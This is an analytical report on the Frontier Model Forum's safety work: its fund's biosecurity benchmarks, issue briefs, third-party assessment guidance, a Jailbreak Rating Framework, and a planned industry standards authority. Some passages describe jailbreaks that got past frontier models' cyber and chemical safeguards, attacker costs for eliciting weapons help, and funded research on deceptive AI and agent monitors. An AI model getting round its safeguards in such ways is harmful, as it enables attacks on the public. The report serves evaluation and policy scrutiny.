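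That conclusion depends on which measure one uses, and the paper's figures for one of them conflict. This looser measure counts an answer if experts rated it either hazardous or both accurate and complete. The paper reports that 47.6% of all answers pass the lower threshold on this measure, but also that at least 76% pass in each of the nine categories, and these figures can't both be right. The stricter measures don't have this problem, but the error is a reason to treat the pilot as a trial of the method, which was its stated purpose, and not as a reliable estimate of risk.

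Experts have to read every answer, which probably limits the benchmark's use. Each expert in the pilot rated between 200 and 400 answers on five scales, whereas a computer can score the virology test in its multiple-choice form. OpenAI's list of ten biological evaluations for Astra doesn't include the bacterial benchmark. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), an outside study of AI systems that do biological research, describes the framework as an important step but criticizes it for focusing on separate tasks without a scale for how serious misuse becomes. The study's own comparison uses an older benchmark, WMDP, which the researchers considered the most standard one.

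The papers are public, but some of the material behind them is restricted. The team reviewed what information could help an attacker, then withheld details of the four later categories and limited the full list of tasks to vetted users. Researchers with a record in AI safety can ask for the complete outline. In December 2025 the Forum described the prompts and the tool for using them as "forthcoming", pending such a review. The restrictions make sense, since an ordered list of tasks could serve as a plan for an attack, but they make it hard for outsiders to check the quality of the prompts.

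### The other 21 grants

The Forum has linked public results to two of the Fund's 23 grants, both from the first round. The number of grants that have produced public results could be considerably higher.

The ten other first-round recipients are missing from the Forum's main accounts, so nobody can search for their papers by recipient. Searching for papers that acknowledge the Fund would also miss some work. For example, none of the three Nemesys Insights papers names a funder, and their link to the Fund comes from the Forum's annual report. The first round also funded research on identifying deceptive behavior by AI, but the Forum hasn't described the findings. Some teams may have shared their findings only with developers or governments.

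The second round's grants date from November 2025 and could run for up to a year, so many projects would only now be finishing. Researchers working on monitoring AI agents and on weaknesses in safeguards may also withhold some findings, because details could help people evade the protections. The human studies by Morgan State University and Nemesys Insights could be especially useful, since they would measure what people can do with a model's help, which neither finished benchmark measures directly.

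SecureBio has already published work closely related to its second-round grant on AI agents. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that correspond to steps on a path to biological harm, so the combined results give some idea of whether a model could complete the whole path. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 and other leading models outperformed the median human expert. But Mueller and Donoughe list the benchmark among SecureBio's 2025 achievements, so much of the work probably came before the November grant, and counting it as a result of that grant would give the Fund too much credit.

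A public list of results would answer most of these questions. Meridian wrote in the Frontier Model Forum's April 2024 announcement that research outcomes "will be publicly available on the website" of the Fund. It is unclear whether the outcomes were posted there. The Forum's annual report covers only the two benchmarks and directs readers to the TIME article for more on the virology test. Its December 2025 announcement of the second round gives no results from the first and does not repeat the promise for the new grantees.

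## The Forum's own work and the goal of independent, standardized evaluation

The Forum's publications are easier to check than the Fund's results, because the Forum lists and dates them. Most describe how its members already test and protect their models. These publications have given competing companies shared terms and the beginnings of shared thresholds. But outside evaluators have produced the clearest examples of tests that compare many companies' models under the same conditions.

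### From expert meetings to issue briefs

The Forum has four workstreams: AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI Security and Frontier AI Frameworks. AI-Bio best shows how they operate. In its annual report, the Forum describes "bi-monthly" meetings of biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies. They discuss how an attacker might use a model, how to test for that, which results should cause concern and what safeguards would help. The Forum drew on these meetings for three issue briefs in less than five months.

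The first, in December 2024, was a taxonomy that sorted biological safety evaluations by method and subject. In March 2025 the Forum proposed three tiers for sharing the results of these evaluations. Developers would publish some information, share some only with trusted experts and keep the rest private, since detailed results could help an attacker or point to a promising method. The May 2025 brief described an "emerging industry consensus" on a core biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. It also gave initial guidance on the evidence for deciding whether a model has reached that threshold.

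This order of work makes sense because companies need common terms before they can compare results. But none of the three briefs, as the Forum describes them, sets a common test, so two developers can accept the same threshold and use different tests to decide whether a model has crossed it.

Companies also reported their results differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published about chemical and biological tests of three models in spring 2025. Each company gave useful details that the others left out. The Forum's reporting tiers were very new at the time, so the comparison is little help in judging their influence. But it shows how much the companies' reporting practices still differed nearly two years after they founded the Forum.

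### What the Forum has published

By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update. Half the briefs deal with evaluations, thresholds and frontier AI frameworks. Most of the others cover security, safeguards and the sharing of information about threats. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles.

Judging by their titles and the Forum's own descriptions, nearly all of these papers codify existing practice. None of the titles suggests a new experiment, uplift study or dataset, though some papers may contain original analysis. The only item the Forum labels as research is the January 2026 update on AI and nuclear security.

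The Forum is more candid about the state of standardization in its technical reports than in its summaries of its achievements. In its April 2025 report on capability assessments, it called its account "a snapshot of current practices" and wrote that developers use distinct methods, depending partly on their resources and on how they expect people to use the model. Two months later, the Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) listed "standardized methods for assessing capabilities" among the things members were still developing. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) noted that every member's framework names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting and evaluating thresholds for them can be difficult.

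The Forum's output falls short of its founders' 2023 plans in several ways. The table covers only the Forum's own publications, including the Jailbreak Rating Framework, released after September 2026.

| Promised in 2023 | Closest Forum publication | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Jailbreak Rating Framework (2026) | Partly: it rates successful attacks but does not make models more resistant |
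| Mechanistic interpretability | None | No match |
| Scalable oversight | *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) | Partly: it concerns supervision through the reasoning a model writes out |
| Independent research access | *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) | Partly: it describes assessments by outsiders but does not set up an access program |
| Emergent behaviors | None | No match by title |
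| Anomaly detection | None | No match by title |
| Public library of evaluations | Two taxonomies of evaluations (December 2024) | Weak: they classify tests but are not themselves tests |

The Fund filled some of these gaps, for example with grants for research on deceptive behavior and on monitors for AI agents. Neither the Forum's own work nor the Fund's grants appear to cover interpretability.

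The Forum has not announced a library, either public as the founders described or restricted, on its publications page. There are good reasons not to build a public one. Questions about dangerous biology could help an attacker, and developers could train their models on published questions, by accident or on purpose, which would make the scores meaningless. A restricted library would have avoided both problems, and the Virology Capabilities Test, which the Forum helped to share among developers, is an example of how one could work.

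The Forum has a better claim to influence over frontier AI frameworks. It says in its annual report that it played "a key role in pioneering" them. Governments also deserve credit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, twice the Forum's membership. It also notes that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies accountable. If so, the Forum's advice on writing them matters more now than it did when frameworks were purely voluntary.

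### What outsiders may check

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from August of that year, deals most directly with the promise of independent evaluation. Outsiders may examine a model's dangerous capabilities or the safeguards meant to contain them. The Forum gives three purposes for such work:

- Confirmation: the assessor checks evaluations or safety claims that the developer has already made.
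- Robustness: the assessor examines the developer's safety claims using different methods.
- Supplementation: the assessor adds expertise to the developer's own.

The access an assessor needs depends on the purpose of the assessment. Confirming a result may take little more than the developer's test materials and records. To measure what a model could do without its safeguards, an assessor needs a version with them turned off, as SecureBio had when it tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI. An assessor with only a customer's access can't easily tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or refuses to use it.

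Much remains at the developer's discretion. In its summary of the report, the Frontier Model Forum writes that assessments "may help" to build confidence "in appropriate contexts", and that it is outlining how members carry them out "where appropriate". A developer could decide that an outside assessment was not appropriate for its newest model without contradicting this wording.

Some discretion is reasonable. Unreleased models are valuable secrets, and few outsiders have both the expertise and the security to handle them. But a company rushing to release a model has a reason to decide it doesn't need outside scrutiny, and that may be when scrutiny is most useful. *Frontier AI auditing*, a report on the same subject from outside the Forum, proposes a stricter arrangement, with defined levels of assurance, deep access to non-public information and continuous monitoring. It argues that frontier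 AI receives less independent scrutiny than aviation, consumer products or finance.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Forum came closer to a common measuring method in autumn 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* is an undated announcement, but the framework was public by November 10, when Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software vulnerabilities. Assessors score each jailbreak, or way around a model's safeguards, in four categories and combine the scores to place it in a tier:

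- Capability gain, which concerns how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do.
- Capability scope, or how wide a range of restricted abilities it opens up.
- Ease of deployment, meaning how readily an attacker could put it to use.
- Ease of discovery, or how easily someone else could find it.

A common scale matters because governments now act on such findings. In July 2026, *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that a British agency had got around the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with jailbreaks that appeared at least as severe as those that had led to export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. Without an agreed measure, the two companies and the governments involved could argue indefinitely over whether the jailbreaks were as severe. Anthropic made a similar point when it shared its own draft severity framework, writing that a common one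 would let developers and governments discuss these risks in consistent terms.

The Forum plans to test whether different assessors using Version 1.0 give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. The second test will be harder, because assessors could agree closely on a rating that has little to do with the damage an attacker would cause. The Forum gave no results from either test in its announcement. It invited comments until December 21, 2026, and said it would review them "in consultation with our members".

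Executives from five of the six member companies praised the framework in the announcement. No Meta executive appeared in it, though there could be many reasons for that.

Even if the ratings prove reliable, the framework would standardize only the last step of an evaluation, which is rating jailbreaks that someone has already found. It doesn't specify who should look for them or how hard. A company whose testers searched for a day could report milder jailbreaks than one whose testers searched for a month, even if the first company's model were easier to break.

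### Who runs the same tests on every model

Forum members share at least one important evaluation, the Virology Capabilities Test, but there is no sign that they share a full set. Outsiders have done more to compare models, especially by testing their safeguards.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests that Gray Swan, an evaluation company, writes and runs itself. By November 2026 it had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its test of safeguards against chemical misuse covered 54 models. A single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of success against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so they stay out of training data.

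*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit FAR.AI, describes a different measure. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. FAR.AI received a grant from the Fund in 2025 for a closely related project, so the Fund may have paid for some of this work.

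On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched its own index (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). It combines four public evaluations with a new one, and models score higher if they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

These tests are independent, and each is standardized because it puts different models under the same conditions. But there are now several rival standards, and a developer can quote whichever suits it. The tests also mostly measure how well safeguards hold, which outsiders can check once a model is released. Measuring dangerous capabilities before release requires the developer's cooperation. Government institutes, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do part of that work.

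The Forum can claim some credit for this testing through the Fund and its help in sharing the virology test. It has also commented on a draft US government standard for testing AI. But most of this testing would probably exist without the Forum, since Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis built their own programs and the British and American institutes are public bodies.

### The plan for a separate standards authority

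OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google, two other founders of the Forum, on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who had called in July for an American organization, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself.

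Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. FINRA, by contrast, answers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explained that the companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

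李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarizes The Information's reporting for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the plan. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as the companies tentatively call it, would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, clarify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. The planners had not settled the rules for membership or whether the authority should run tests itself. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources for the job and wanted to add to its tests, but they had not decided how to divide the work.

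The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The latest detailed reports are from late September, and it is uncertain whether the companies will meet either date. The planners had discussed several well-known candidates to lead it but had not yet approached all of them.

The plan can be read as evidence that the Forum fell short of its first objective. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported that, three years after the Forum's launch, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all calling for independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asked governments to strengthen the public institutions that carry out such evaluations. The companies would have little reason to ask if the Forum had already met the need, and if they thought it could,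 they might have expanded it instead of starting again.

On a more generous reading, the Forum has spent three years producing the agreed terms, thresholds and ways to compare findings that any standards body will need. Its membership helps explain why a stronger body might have to start elsewhere. According to 李, the White House plan stalled partly because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed it. Meta has a seat on the Forum's board, so proposals for binding rules could easily divide the members.

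The first reading fits the evidence on evaluations better, because the Forum left outside testing and the certification of auditors to each company's judgment. The second reading may prove right about the preparatory work, but 李 mentions the Forum only as an earlier body with similar aims, and The Straits Times traces the idea to Hassabis. If the authority adopts the Forum's thresholds or its jailbreak ratings, the case for the Forum will be much stronger.

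### Critics and the Forum's reply

Much of the criticism in 2026 concerned self-regulation in general rather than the Forum's record. Stan reported that Bill Gates considered self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, had also criticized it. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez supports guardrails but objects to the largest companies deciding what they are. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but his concern is fair. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the new authority could become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers.

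李 cites an unnamed critic who had taken part in work related to the Forum and doubted that such organizations really solve the problems of governing AI. In the critic's view, companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new institution. The criticism includes no detail about what the Forum did wrong, but it applies equally well to the authority that would follow the Forum.

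The Forum defends its record by citing a mission broader than its first objective. In the annual report, Meserole called the Forum's technical reports the most comprehensive resource to date on putting frontier AI risk management into practice. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, he listed an information-sharing mechanism first among the Forum's achievements, followed by the more than $10 million in research funding.

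An industry body has an advantage in information-sharing. In March 2025 the member companies signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts to steal them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Competitors are unlikely to exchange such details through an organization they don't trust, and an outside auditor could not make them do so. But the agreement covers only the companies, although the Forum's mandate was for a mechanism that also included civil society and government. The Forum says it wants to refine the arrangement over time to support work with others in the field.
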